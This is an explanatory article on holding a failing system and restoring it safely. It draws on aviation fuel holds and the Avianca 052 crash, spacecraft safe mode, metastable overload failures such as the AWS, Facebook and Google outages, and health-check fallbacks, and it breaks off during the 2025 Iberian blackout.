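### Aircraft in a holding pattern

Aviation has detailed rules for a hold that uses up a limited supply, in this case fuel. When an airport can't accept an aircraft yet, a controller may tell the crew to fly a racetrack-shaped loop at a fixed point. The leg towards that point lasts one minute at or below 14,000 feet and a minute and a half above, according to CFI Notebook's *Aircraft Holding Procedures*.

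According to the FAA's *Section 6. Holding Aircraft*, part of the US regulator's instructions to controllers, controllers give the crew a point beyond which it may not continue, holding instructions and an expect-further-clearance time, which is their estimate of when the aircraft can move on. The crew also uses that time to know when to proceed if the radio fails, but it doesn't take the aircraft's fuel into account. In Australia, a holding pilot must, when necessary, tell controllers the latest time at which the aircraft can divert to another airport, as Bob Tait explains in a guide for pilots. The latest diversion time is a better basis for a deadline because it depends on the fuel on board rather than a traffic forecast.

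### Avianca Flight 052

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 flying from Medellín in Colombia to New York's Kennedy airport ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the US accident investigation agency's report, found nothing wrong with the engines or the fuel system. The aircraft had left with more than six hours' fuel for a flight that should have taken 4 hours and 40 minutes.

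Fog and strong winds had slowed landings at Kennedy. The FAA's traffic managers had planned for 33 arrivals an hour because they expected better weather and some cancellations. Only one runway remained usable, and the FAA's performance standards put its capacity at 23 arrivals an hour. At those rates, the queue of arriving aircraft would grow by ten an hour.

Controllers put Flight 052 on hold three times, for 19, 29 and 29 minutes. At 7:42 p.m., just before the second hold, the flight engineer recorded 17,000 pounds of fuel. The flight plan allowed 7,600 pounds for flying from New York to Boston, the alternate airport, and 4,800 for half an hour of holding there. That left 4,600 pounds, enough for about 30 minutes of holding. By this rough calculation, the crew had to leave for Boston by about 8:12 p.m. to arrive with that half-hour reserve intact.

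At about 8:09 p.m., the crew asked about delays at Boston. The controller replied that Boston was accepting traffic and that the flight might have to hold for another 30 minutes on its way to New York. The crew continued towards New York and entered the third hold at 8:18 p.m. Diverting to Boston may not have worked either. Even before take-off, the forecast there had been too poor for Boston to serve as an alternate airport, and by 8:50 p.m. visibility there was an eighth of a mile.

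During the third hold, the expected clearance time moved from 8:30 to 8:39 and then to 9:05 p.m. The NTSB thinks the crew may have treated the earlier times as promises. After hearing the 9:05 time, the first officer told the controller that they needed "priority" and could hold for about five minutes. When the controller asked again for their alternate airport, he said it was Boston, but they could no longer reach it and would run out of fuel.

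A second controller, who was arranging the flight's approach by telephone, missed that last answer. He told the next control unit only that the flight could hold for five more minutes. The flight left the hold at 8:47 p.m. Controllers handled it routinely and had it fly a full circle to make room for other traffic. It took 36 minutes to reach the runway. The captain flew the approach badly in the changing wind, couldn't see the runway and had to go around.

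The captain then told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer told controllers that the plane was running out of fuel but never used the word "emergency". When a controller proposed a route 15 miles to the northeast and asked whether that was fine for their fuel, the first officer said, "I guess so". The engines began to stop about six minutes later.

The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to report an emergency. It also listed poor traffic management and the lack of clear standard terms for low fuel as contributing factors. Board member Christopher Hart rejected the point about terminology because "Mayday" and "emergency" already had clear meanings. He was right about the last few minutes, when the captain had asked for the word "emergency". But Boeing's bulletins had told 707 operators to request "priority handling" when fuel was low,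 and controllers had no prescribed response to that phrase.

### The rules after Avianca

Within months, the FAA reminded airlines that pilots must know the standard phrases, and had managers brief controllers on the need to question unclear messages. A common international procedure took much longer. IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, sets out three steps that the UN's aviation agency introduced in November 2012:

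- The captain asks about delays when the flight may land with less than its final reserve plus the fuel needed to reach an alternate airport.
- The captain declares "minimum fuel" when the flight has committed to one airport and any change to its clearance might mean landing with less than the final reserve.
- The captain declares "Mayday fuel" when the flight is going to land with less than the final reserve even at the nearest safe airport.

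For a jet, the final reserve is enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airport. ALPA Japan, a pilots' association, gives the examples of 3,000 pounds for a Boeing 737 and 11,000 for a 747. A crew therefore declares an emergency while it still expects to land with fuel in the tanks. Flight 052 reached the runway with about nine minutes of fuel left, so under these rules its captain would have had to call Mayday well before the first approach.

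Declaring minimum fuel gives a flight no priority, but controllers must tell the crew about further delays and pass on the aircraft's fuel state when they hand the flight to another unit. The handover requirement would have dealt directly with the message lost on the telephone in 1990. EASA's *In-Flight Fuel Management* (2013), a bulletin from the European regulator, noted that EU rules did not yet require these calls and urged airlines to adopt them anyway.

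### Spacecraft safe mode

A solar-powered space probe can hold for much longer than an aircraft because sunlight keeps recharging its batteries. It enters safe mode when its software detects a problem and has no more specific response. The probe switches off equipment it doesn't need and turns to a position where it can generate more power than it uses, keep a stable temperature and receive commands (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019, *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*). Engineers on Earth then have time to find the cause.

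Pujari and colleagues fitted curves to data on 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft. The curves give an average of 245 days between events and 56 hours per recovery, so a typical spacecraft spends about 1% of its time recovering. The averages vary by mission. For one Mars mission, they were 186 days and 76 hours.

Nearly three-quarters of recoveries took no more than three days. In the best-fitting curve, 95% of recoveries average about two days and the other 5% cluster around nine, so a team that planned only for the average would be unprepared for about one event in twenty. Some recoveries take longer still. SatNews' *Safe Mode* reports that NASA's MAVEN probe returned to normal work at Mars in May 2022 after an extended safe mode, having switched to navigating by the stars.

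Much of a recovery can be spent waiting for people. The 56 hours include the wait for the next scheduled radio contact, the investigation, the correction and signal travel time. For a proposed Mars orbiter, Pujari and colleagues assumed one contact every three days. A fault at a random moment would then go unnoticed for a day and a half on average. More frequent contacts would shorten the hold, but they use expensive antenna time.

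Safe mode also uses up the mission's time. The proposed orbiter would have electric engines that have to run for weeks or months, and each day of missed thrust could delay its arrival by more than a day. Other work can only be done at a set time. NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter on 4 April 2025, and again 45 minutes after it, according to Pasadena Now's *JPL Engineers Restore NASA's Juno Spacecraft After Safe Mode Events at Jupiter* (2025). The probe recovered, but it couldn't repeat any observations it had missed on that pass.

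### Setting a deadline for a computing hold

An operator can set a deadline by listing everything the hold uses up, finding when the first of these will run out, and subtracting the time needed to leave the hold. Suppose the online shop's hold begins at 2:45 a.m. Orders arrive at half the rate the shop can process them, so the backlog takes as long to clear as the hold lasted. The shop wants to clear the backlog before traffic rises at 6:00.

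| Limit | Latest end of the hold |
|---|---|
| The first server credentials expire | 3:45 |
| The backlog must clear by 6:00 | 4:22 |
| The order queue runs out of space | 4:30 |

The credentials limit how long the hold can last. If leaving the hold takes 15 minutes, the operator might set her deadline at 3:30. But the first attempt may fail, as Flight 052's first approach did, so she should allow time for two and set the deadline at 3:15.

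Some options disappear before the hold fails. If a database update scheduled for 3:00 would make it impossible to return to the old version of the software, she needs to decide before then whether to roll back, or postpone the update. Similarly, Avianca's crew could no longer divert to Boston, even though their aircraft could still fly for more than an hour.

When the operator starts the hold, she should write down the deadline and the name of the person who will decide what to do next. Here that could be the engineer she paged, or the operator herself if he hasn't answered by 3:15. That person can attempt a repair, move to a different hold, such as refusing new orders, or extend the current one. An extension is safe only if the limit has changed, for instance because someone has renewed the credentials by hand. A message from the payment provider that it expects to recover in ten minutes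 is useful, but the credentials still expire at the same time.

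## Restoring service after a hold

An operator who ends a hold before its deadline can still bring the system down again, because the load is heaviest in the first few minutes after the system returns. Clients that have been waiting may all reconnect at once, which engineers call a thundering herd. Queues are full of old work, and the less spare capacity the system has, the longer they take to clear. Caches, the fast stores that normally answer most requests, may be empty.

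An empty cache alone can cause a second outage. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache is empty after a restart, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times as many as it can handle. If the cache answers a share h of requests, the service can accept 300 / (1 − h) a second, which is 300 when the cache is empty, 600 when it answers 50% of requests and 1,500 when it answers 80%.

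The cache may also fail to refill. An application usually stores an item in the cache after fetching it from the database. If the database is so overloaded that the fetch times out, the application has nothing to store, and the next request for the same item goes to the database too.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

That loop is a metastable failure, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, and clients resend them, which raises the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests keep timing out and clients keep resending them.

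A backlog takes some time to trigger resends. Suppose clients wait 3 seconds before resending. If 700 requests arrive each second and the service handles 600, the queue grows by 100 a second. After 18 seconds it holds 1,800 requests, and a new request has to wait 3 seconds. If the interference ends before then, few requests will have timed out and the service will recover by itself.

Once every request goes out twice, an operator has to cut the number of original requests below 500 a second to be sure of recovery, because 500 × 2 = 1,000. Cutting it from 700 to 600 still leaves 1,200 requests a second. After the queue has cleared and clients have stopped resending, the service can take 700 again. Huang and colleagues give a general rule for the safe load:

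safe load = normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity).

The two terms in the denominator are multiplied together. If clients can resend a request twice, the load can triple and the safe load falls to 333. If the overload also halves the server's capacity, the safe load falls to 167. A service above its safe load may still recover, depending on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts.

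An experiment by Huang and colleagues on a database with three copies shows how narrow the margin can be. The database handled about 6,200 requests a second, and clients resent a request up to four times, waiting 3 seconds each time. The researchers then briefly took away most of the main copy's processing power.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
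| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 30% lower | Recovered |

In the failed run, clients sent about 20,000 requests a second, but the database completed only 600. One second less of interference would have prevented the failure, so even a brief automatic hold can be valuable if it starts early enough.

### How often this happens

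Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for metastable failures, in which a temporary trigger is followed by a loop that keeps the system overloaded. They found 21 and added one from Twitter, which they studied with internal data. The 22 failures came from 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over the previous decade were metastable.

The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers reduced the load directly in more than 55% of cases, for example by refusing requests or limiting their rate. They also restarted servers to clear queues, added capacity, or changed a policy such as the number of retries.

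The 21 public cases are only about 3.5% of the reports searched, so metastable failures seem to be rare but long-lasting. Neither figure is a reliable base rate, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages and often leave out the details needed to recognise a loop. Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement, and they mark several cases as only plausible.

The Twitter case shows that reducing load is not always enough to restore a service. During a test at peak traffic, a core service's queue grew, and the queued requests took up more memory. The service then spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that is no longer needed, and had less time to handle requests. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below a level the service had handled well earlier, but the success rate kept falling. It recovered only after they restarted the service.

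Engineers who misunderstand the loop can make the next failure worse. After a 2014 outage of an AWS database, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying a struggling service. About a year later, a different AWS database failed when its servers kept retrying in the same way. Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests after one outage, and in a later outage that logging made each retry use more resources.

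### Predicting recovery and explaining the loop

An operator needs to know how much load to remove and how long recovery will take. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, October 2025) offers a way to calculate both. It describes a server by the length of its queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. For each combination, the model, a continuous-time Markov chain, gives the rate at which either number rises or falls. The longer the queue, the more likely a new request is to time out and join those waiting to be retried. The model yields the average time the server takes to return from a full queue to a normal one.

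Their main example is a server that completes 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and retry three times. A surge to 20 requests a second fills the queue with about 100 requests, so clients at the back wait about 10 seconds. In a simulation, the queue was still full ten minutes after the surge ended. When the researchers instead limited arrivals to 8 a second after the surge, the server recovered quickly.

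The simpler rule would have required a much deeper cut in arrivals, because if every request can be sent four times, it guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second. Limiting arrivals to 8 a second is probably enough here because the wait is only slightly longer than the clients' timeout. The model also predicts that recovery takes much longer once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests, which is a good reason to limit the queue's length.

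Alvaro and colleagues prove that a full queue in their model always drains eventually, so the failure isn't strictly permanent, but it may drain too slowly to help an operator. For a system of two servers, their measure of the time needed to settle was 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. They checked the model mainly against simulations and had to adjust it to match them, so its predictions for a particular service depend on a good simulation of that service.

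*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., June 2026) argues that overload is only a symptom, and that the underlying fault is a cycle of components, each of which acts to restore its own balance but upsets the next one. In this account, the fault becomes a failure when the system handles the harmful actions before the helpful ones.

In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' version of the retry example, a server can handle 35 requests in each time step and receives 30 new ones. After a long surge, it spends most of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered. They predict that the server will recover without a cut in load if it handles new requests first. It would then answer the 30 new requests before they time out, so they would cause no repeats, and it could use its spare capacity of 5 requests per step to work through the backlog.

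They also predict failures that don't look like a retry storm. At a large gaming platform, a program managed a group of servers that each sent it a regular signal. After some crashed, the rest were too busy to send their signals on time. The program put the silent servers to sleep and woke idle ones to replace them. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so those still running became even busier and failed to send their signals on time too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

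The proposed fix is to delay each sleep command for longer than the wake-up time plus the time limit for a signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the limit is 10, the program should wait more than 70 seconds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this works in a model of the platform, assuming, among other things, that servers recover as soon as enough of them are active.

The two accounts conflict less than the newer paper suggests. Huang and colleagues could describe serving new requests first as a policy change that reduces the increase in load. Cutting the number of players would probably have ended the gaming failure too, since less busy servers would have sent their signals on time. The newer account is more useful to designers, who can look for harmful cycles before anything fails. During an outage, an operator usually can't change the order in which a server handles its work, but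 can refuse requests.

### AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows that much of an outage can come after the repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes a fault in the automation that updates DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of a program were updating the records at once. One was unusually delayed and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the DNS record for the database's main address in the region empty. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

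| Pacific time | Event | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 pm | The DNS record becomes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail | Trigger |
| From 11:48 pm | EC2 virtual servers that are already running continue to work | Hold |
| 11:48 pm to 2:24 am | EC2's leases on its physical machines gradually expire | Prolonged the outage |
| 1:15 am | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and tools | Hold |
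| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records | Repair |
| From 2:25 am | The lease system tries to renew leases across the region and collapses | Prolonged the outage |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and restart selected machines in the lease system | Hold, with a restart to clear queues |
| 5:28 am | All leases are back, and some new servers start | Recovery |
| 6:21 am | A backlog delays network settings for new servers | Prolonged the outage |
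| 6:45 am | Engineers stop the queue of Redshift replacements from growing | Hold |
| 9:36 am | Engineers disable automatic health-check failovers | Hold |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed | Recovery |
| 11:23 am | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests | Start of the exit |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 is back to normal | End of the limits |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers turn automatic failovers back on | End of that hold |
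| 21 October, 4:05 am | The last affected Redshift clusters are available | Recovery |

EC2 took 14 hours to recover fully, more than 11 of them after the DNS repair. EC2 keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews the lease every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. A machine without a lease can keep running its existing virtual servers but can't accept new ones.

When DynamoDB returned, so many machines needed new leases that the attempts timed out before the system could finish them, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several measures before deciding at 4:14 am, an hour and 49 minutes after the DNS repair, to limit incoming work and restart selected machines. The system then renewed every lease in 74 minutes. A tested procedure might have saved much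 of the time before that decision. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a workshop paper, notes that control-plane services like this one are often central to such outages.

Renewing the leases left the next system, Network Manager, with hours of delayed changes to process. Network Manager sends new servers their network settings, so new servers started without a working network connection. The health checks for AWS's load balancers tested some of these servers before their connections were ready and got alternating results, so the load balancers repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back. This overloaded the health-check system and triggered automatic failovers, which took more capacity out of service. Disabling the failovers at 9:36 am returned all the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors.

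The limits on EC2 requests meant that customers kept getting errors when they asked for new servers. Engineers kept some limits in place for more than three hours after new servers were working normally again. AWS doesn't explain whether it could have lifted them sooner, but a second collapse would probably have hurt customers more than the wait did. AWS made a similar trade-off with Lambda, which runs short programs for customers. It delayed background jobs to serve requests for which someone was waiting, then gradually removed the limits and cleared the backlog by 2:15 pm.

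Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, had the longest delay. Login credentials expired on some of its clusters, so the automation tried to replace the underlying servers. EC2 couldn't supply new ones, so the clusters were stuck halfway through the replacement and couldn't answer queries. Replacement servers began to launch at 2:46 pm, and staff needed until 4:05 the next morning to restore every cluster. A limit on simultaneous replacements, or a check that EC2 could supply servers before starting one, would have left fewer clusters stuck.

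AWS has promised to test the lease system's recovery at scale. It also plans to slow incoming network changes when the queue gets long and to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. The first two measures deal directly with recovery from an outage, whatever its cause.

### Turning everything off

Facebook had to take a more drastic step in 2010. An automated system checked configuration values in the cache and replaced invalid ones with a copy from a database. According to Facebook, engineers changed the database copy to a value that the system treated as invalid. Every client tried to correct it, sending the databases hundreds of thousands of queries a second. When a query failed, the client treated the error as another invalid value and deleted it from the cache, which caused more queries.

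Correcting the original value therefore didn't end the overload. Engineers stopped all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the whole site. Once the databases had recovered, the engineers let users back slowly. The outage lasted about two and a half hours, and Facebook left the correction system switched off afterwards. Shutting down a site that already barely works can be the right hold, because the remaining traffic may be preventing its recovery.

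The restart prolonged Google Cloud's June 2025 outage. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that a faulty policy record spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control, the software that checks requests. According to Google's report, reproduced on the status page of its customer Ventrata, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had finished switching off the faulty code with a "red button", and smaller regions began to recover.

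In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database table and overloaded it. According to Cyber Security News, the software didn't space out its attempts with random delays. Google had to limit how quickly new copies started, and recovery there took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The red button had switched off the fault in every region, but full recovery in this one took about four times as long as switching off the fault.

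### Coming back in stages

Restoring service is safer when clients reconnect at different times. Suppose 12,000 clients lose their connection and the service can accept 300 new connections a second. If they all reconnect at once, the service receives 40 times as many connections as it can accept in a second. If each client waits a random time of up to a minute, about 200 reconnect each second. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends combining random delays with exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failure, for instance from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. Backoff alone can make clients return in waves because they all wait the same time.

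Backoff usually has a maximum wait, so clients that never give up will eventually retry at a constant rate. AWS therefore also limits the number of retries. One method gives each client a supply of tokens and uses one for each retry. A client that runs out may retry only at a slow, fixed rate. AWS prefers this to cutting off a failing service with a circuit breaker, which can add significantly to recovery time. *Retry behavior* lists random delays and a retry quota among the standard settings in AWS's current client software.

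Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If a request passes through five layers and each tries three times, a single click can cause 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 database queries. AWS usually retries at only one layer. It adds delays to scheduled jobs too, but gives each machine the same delay every time, so any overload follows a regular pattern and its cause is easier to find.

The operator can then admit users in steps. Suppose the online shop had to close its site and its cache is empty. Its servers can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 700. Its database can handle 200, and the operator keeps the expected database load below 100 in case clients send every request twice.

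| Customers admitted | Requests per second | Share the cache must already answer | Requests reaching the database per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | None | 70 |
| 30% | 210 | 60% | 84 |
| 60% | 420 | 80% | 84 |
| 100% | 700 | 90% | 70 |

The first customers' requests fill the cache for those who follow. The operator could also load the most popular products into the cache before admitting anyone, as long as that work stays within the database's limit. The servers could handle every customer's request being sent twice at 60% but not at 100%, so the operator should take the last step only when the queue is empty and retries are rare.

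Before each step, the shop should also meet a measured condition, such as fewer than 0.5% of requests failing and an average wait under half a second. The operator has to watch long enough for trouble to appear, which Azure Front Door's checks did not do in October 2025. If a condition isn't met, the operator should go back to the previous step before a queue forms. The shop can process its queued orders at a limited rate while customers return, and turn recommendations on last because they add load and aren't essential.

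Twitter's engineers found that lowering the load isn't always enough to restore service, so the procedure also needs a way to clear queues. The shop can discard page requests that customers have abandoned, but it must store unpaid orders somewhere safe before restarting a server.

Only a rehearsal can show whether a procedure for restoring service works. In 2026, Meta described exercises in which it cuts the power to an entire data-centre region without preparing it first. A region is typically 50 to 60 times the size of the units Meta had tested before. When the power returns, millions of services have to start and find one another.

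The hardest part was starting the control programs for Twine, Meta's system for running services. Nothing else in the region can start without them, and if two of them depend on each other to start, neither can. Meta now tests for such circular dependencies before it releases new software, and it has built a separate recovery kit that can start Twine if the tests miss one.

The exercises also showed that Twine's shutdown signals could switch off the programs coordinating the shutdown. Some services then never received their signal, and Twine lost track of them. Meta considered keeping a list of programs that should not get the signal, but chose to have the control programs ignore power-related shutdown signals, which is easier to maintain.

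Meta worked up to the full test gradually, starting with new regions not yet in use and copies of live regions, then moving to its newest and smallest live regions. Finally, it cut the power to large regions that run storage, AI and data-analysis work. Meta accepts brief errors during these tests, but not lost data, permanent damage or lasting harm outside the region.

Meta's account doesn't give recovery times or the number of tests that went wrong, so other companies can copy the method but can't judge how soon it would help. Earlier exercises mostly covered storage and databases. Meta is now preparing to cut power to regions serving live users, whose apps will try to reconnect during the test.

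## When a protective fallback makes an outage worse

Meta's drills helped it recover from an outage of about six hours on 4 October 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. The outage was harder to end because of one of the company's own safeguards, which takes a site out of use when it loses contact with the company's data centres. This works well when one site has a problem, but that day every site lost contact at once, so the safeguard took them all out of use.

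### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private network called the backbone. Smaller sites around the world link the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens the app, the nearest small site fetches their feed from a data centre. The small sites also answer DNS queries for names such as facebook.com.

Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to a command issued during routine maintenance. The command was meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. A bug in Facebook's tool for auditing such commands kept the tool from stopping this one.

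Each DNS server uses the routing protocol BGP to announce that it is ready for queries. If a server can't reach the data centres, it withdraws the announcement so that queries go elsewhere, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty. This time no server could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their announcements. The servers still worked, but the rest of the internet had no route to them.

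Engineers couldn't get into the data centres remotely, because both the normal network and the out-of-band network for emergencies were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. The equipment was also deliberately designed to be hard to modify, even for someone with physical access.

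Once the backbone was working again, Facebook couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have endangered the electrical systems and the caches. Engineers increased the load gradually, as they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline, though they had never practised losing the backbone.

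### What the withdrawal added

Outside measurements help separate the effects of the backbone failure from those of the DNS withdrawal. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) describes what Cloudflare saw, and *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021) describes what ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, saw.

| Time (UTC) | Observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
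| 15:39 | Facebook withdraws hundreds of routes and restores most of them almost immediately, but not those to its DNS servers | Medina |
| About 15:50 | Cloudflare's public DNS resolver can no longer find facebook.com | Martinho and Strickx |
| About 21:00 | Facebook starts announcing routes again | Martinho and Strickx |
| 21:20 | Cloudflare's resolver can find facebook.com | Martinho and Strickx |
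| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook | Medina |

The outage lasted about five and a half hours if it ended when the site's domain name resolved again, or seven if it ended when most people could use the site.

The apps would have failed even if the DNS servers had kept their routes, because the small sites couldn't fetch anything from the data centres. Medina found connection errors shortly before DNS failed and for some time after it returned. One internet provider still had 259 of its usual 309 routes to Facebook during the outage, and nearly all the missing ones led to DNS servers. *Facebook Outage of 2021*, a set of university course notes, reports that one IP address for facebook.com stayed reachable for much of the day, although nobody could look it up. Anyone who knew it would probably have seen little more than an error page.

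In Google's June 2019 outage, by comparison, Medina notes that the company's routes stayed in place, but traffic still stopped at the edge of its network because the routers there had no internal routes.

The withdrawal also broke internal tools that relied on DNS and shifted part of the burden to other companies. Apps and people kept retrying, and DNS resolvers worldwide received 30 times their usual number of queries, according to Martinho and Strickx. In Krebs on Security (2021), the head of Packet Clearing House, an organisation that supports internet infrastructure, reported a 40% global increase in stray DNS traffic.

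The withdrawal therefore probably lengthened the outage, though it didn't cause it. Facebook doesn't estimate how much time it added or explain why the emergency network failed. The company told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add to its published account.

### How a correct rule fails

The general problem is correlated withdrawal, in which many parts of a system take themselves out of use for the same reason. A rule for removing a faulty part assumes that the other parts are healthy and can take over its work. If all the parts share the fault, or the others have too little spare capacity, removal makes the outage worse.

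Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and 700 arrive every second, so each server runs at 70% of capacity. If a load balancer removes some servers, the rest must handle the same 700 requests.

| Servers removed | Load on each remaining server |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 117% |
| 5 | 140% |

The service can lose three servers and still carry its load, but with no spare capacity. If a false health check then removes a fourth, the remaining six are overloaded and answer their health checks late, so the load balancer may remove them too.

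In Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer*, a small web application failed this way because its health check needed an answer from the database. Under heavy load the database became slow, the checks timed out and the load balancer removed the application's servers. Without that traffic, the database recovered. The servers then passed their checks, traffic returned and the cycle began again. Nobody was paged, because the alerts required 15 minutes of downtime and each cycle was shorter than that.

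### Limiting how much can withdraw

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum number of servers that the load balancer must keep in use, whatever the health checks report. Load balancers such as the open-source Envoy have a related safeguard called a panic threshold. If the share of healthy servers falls below this threshold, 50% by default, Envoy ignores the health checks and spreads traffic across all the servers (Envoy, *Panic threshold*).

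The next table compares these options when four of the ten servers fail their health checks, assuming that the load balancer divides requests evenly and that a broken server answers none of the requests it receives.

| Response | Requests answered if the four are broken | Requests answered if the checks are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all four, without load shedding | At most 86%, and far fewer if overload slows the servers | The same |
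| Remove all four and shed the excess load | 86% | 86% |
| Keep at least seven servers in use | 86% | 100% |
| Send traffic to all ten | 60% | 100% |

The floor does well in both columns because it matches the load. Keeping seven servers in use includes one that may be broken, but it prevents the other six from being overloaded. Sending traffic to all ten is safer if the checks are wrong. If they are right, it is worse, and may do even worse than 60%, because many load balancers favour the server with the fewest unfinished requests. Cui, in *Amazon Builders' Library in focus*, warns that a broken server that fails requests quickly can then attract more requests than a healthy one.

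Envoy's default panic threshold would not help this service in time. It has no effect when six of the ten servers (60%) are healthy, even though all six are overloaded. For a service that runs at 70% of capacity, a threshold of about 70% makes more sense. Envoy also looks for spare capacity in backup groups of servers before it ignores the health checks.

Operators can instead configure Envoy to send no traffic in panic mode. This gives struggling servers a chance to recover, but no requests succeed in the meantime. Envoy's documentation recommends this setting only for services that tend to fail completely, since it is better to keep sending requests to a service that can still answer some of them.

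AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* explains that its DNS service treats every server as healthy once all of them appear unhealthy. This protects against a health check that is wrong everywhere. But if nine of ten servers fail their checks, the fallback doesn't trigger, and the last server receives all the traffic, seven times what it can handle.

### Slower removal, second opinions and separate access

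Limiting how fast servers can be removed gives people time to notice a mistake. If the load balancer may remove only one server every five minutes, a faulty check that marks all ten as broken will take 15 minutes to overload the service. But the limit also keeps broken servers in use for longer. If three of the ten are really broken, two in nine requests fail for the first five minutes and one in eight for the next five. Codemia's *Health Checks That Don't Take Down Your Whole Fleet* recommends requiring several failed checks in a row before removing a server, which filters out brief faults but not lasting ones.

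A site can also compare its own condition with that of other sites. A DNS site that has lost the data centres should withdraw if it is the only one, but withdrawing gains nothing if every site has lost them. The site needs a working connection to find out, and the fault may have cut that too. Sites are known to disagree about what is healthy during internet partitions, when whole regions can't reach one another. AWS's DNS service deals with this by treating a server as healthy even if only some of the health checkers it can still reach consider it healthy. This keeps more servers in use, including some that many users can't reach.

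Facebook could have avoided the need for such a comparison by designating a few DNS sites that never withdraw their routes. Those sites would sometimes send users over a bad connection, so Facebook could give their routes a lower preference than the other sites' routes. Networks would then use them only after the other sites had withdrawn theirs.

Engineers also need a way to reach the control systems that doesn't rely on the network they are repairing. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, written before Facebook published its detailed account, recommends separate infrastructure, routes and DNS names for those systems. It also recommends placing some DNS servers with an outside provider. Amazon already used two outside providers for its own shopping site, according to Medina. Facebook couldn't easily switch to one during the outage, because other networks could keep the old list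 of its DNS servers for up to two days.

A second network costs money and gives attackers another target. Facebook argued that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable trade-off for the locks on its buildings, but it doesn't justify an emergency network that fails with the main one. The best test is to disconnect the main network and see whether engineers can still log in.

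### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Each protective disconnection increased the strain on the equipment still connected. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, calls the event the first of its kind.

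The cause was overvoltage, a voltage above the range that equipment can tolerate. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that motors absorb reactive power, while power lines that carry little current produce it.

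In the half hour before the collapse, two bouts of oscillation disturbed the grid. Operators damped them by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France. Each line then carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. These measures corrected the oscillations and the low voltage but left the grid more exposed to further rises in voltage.

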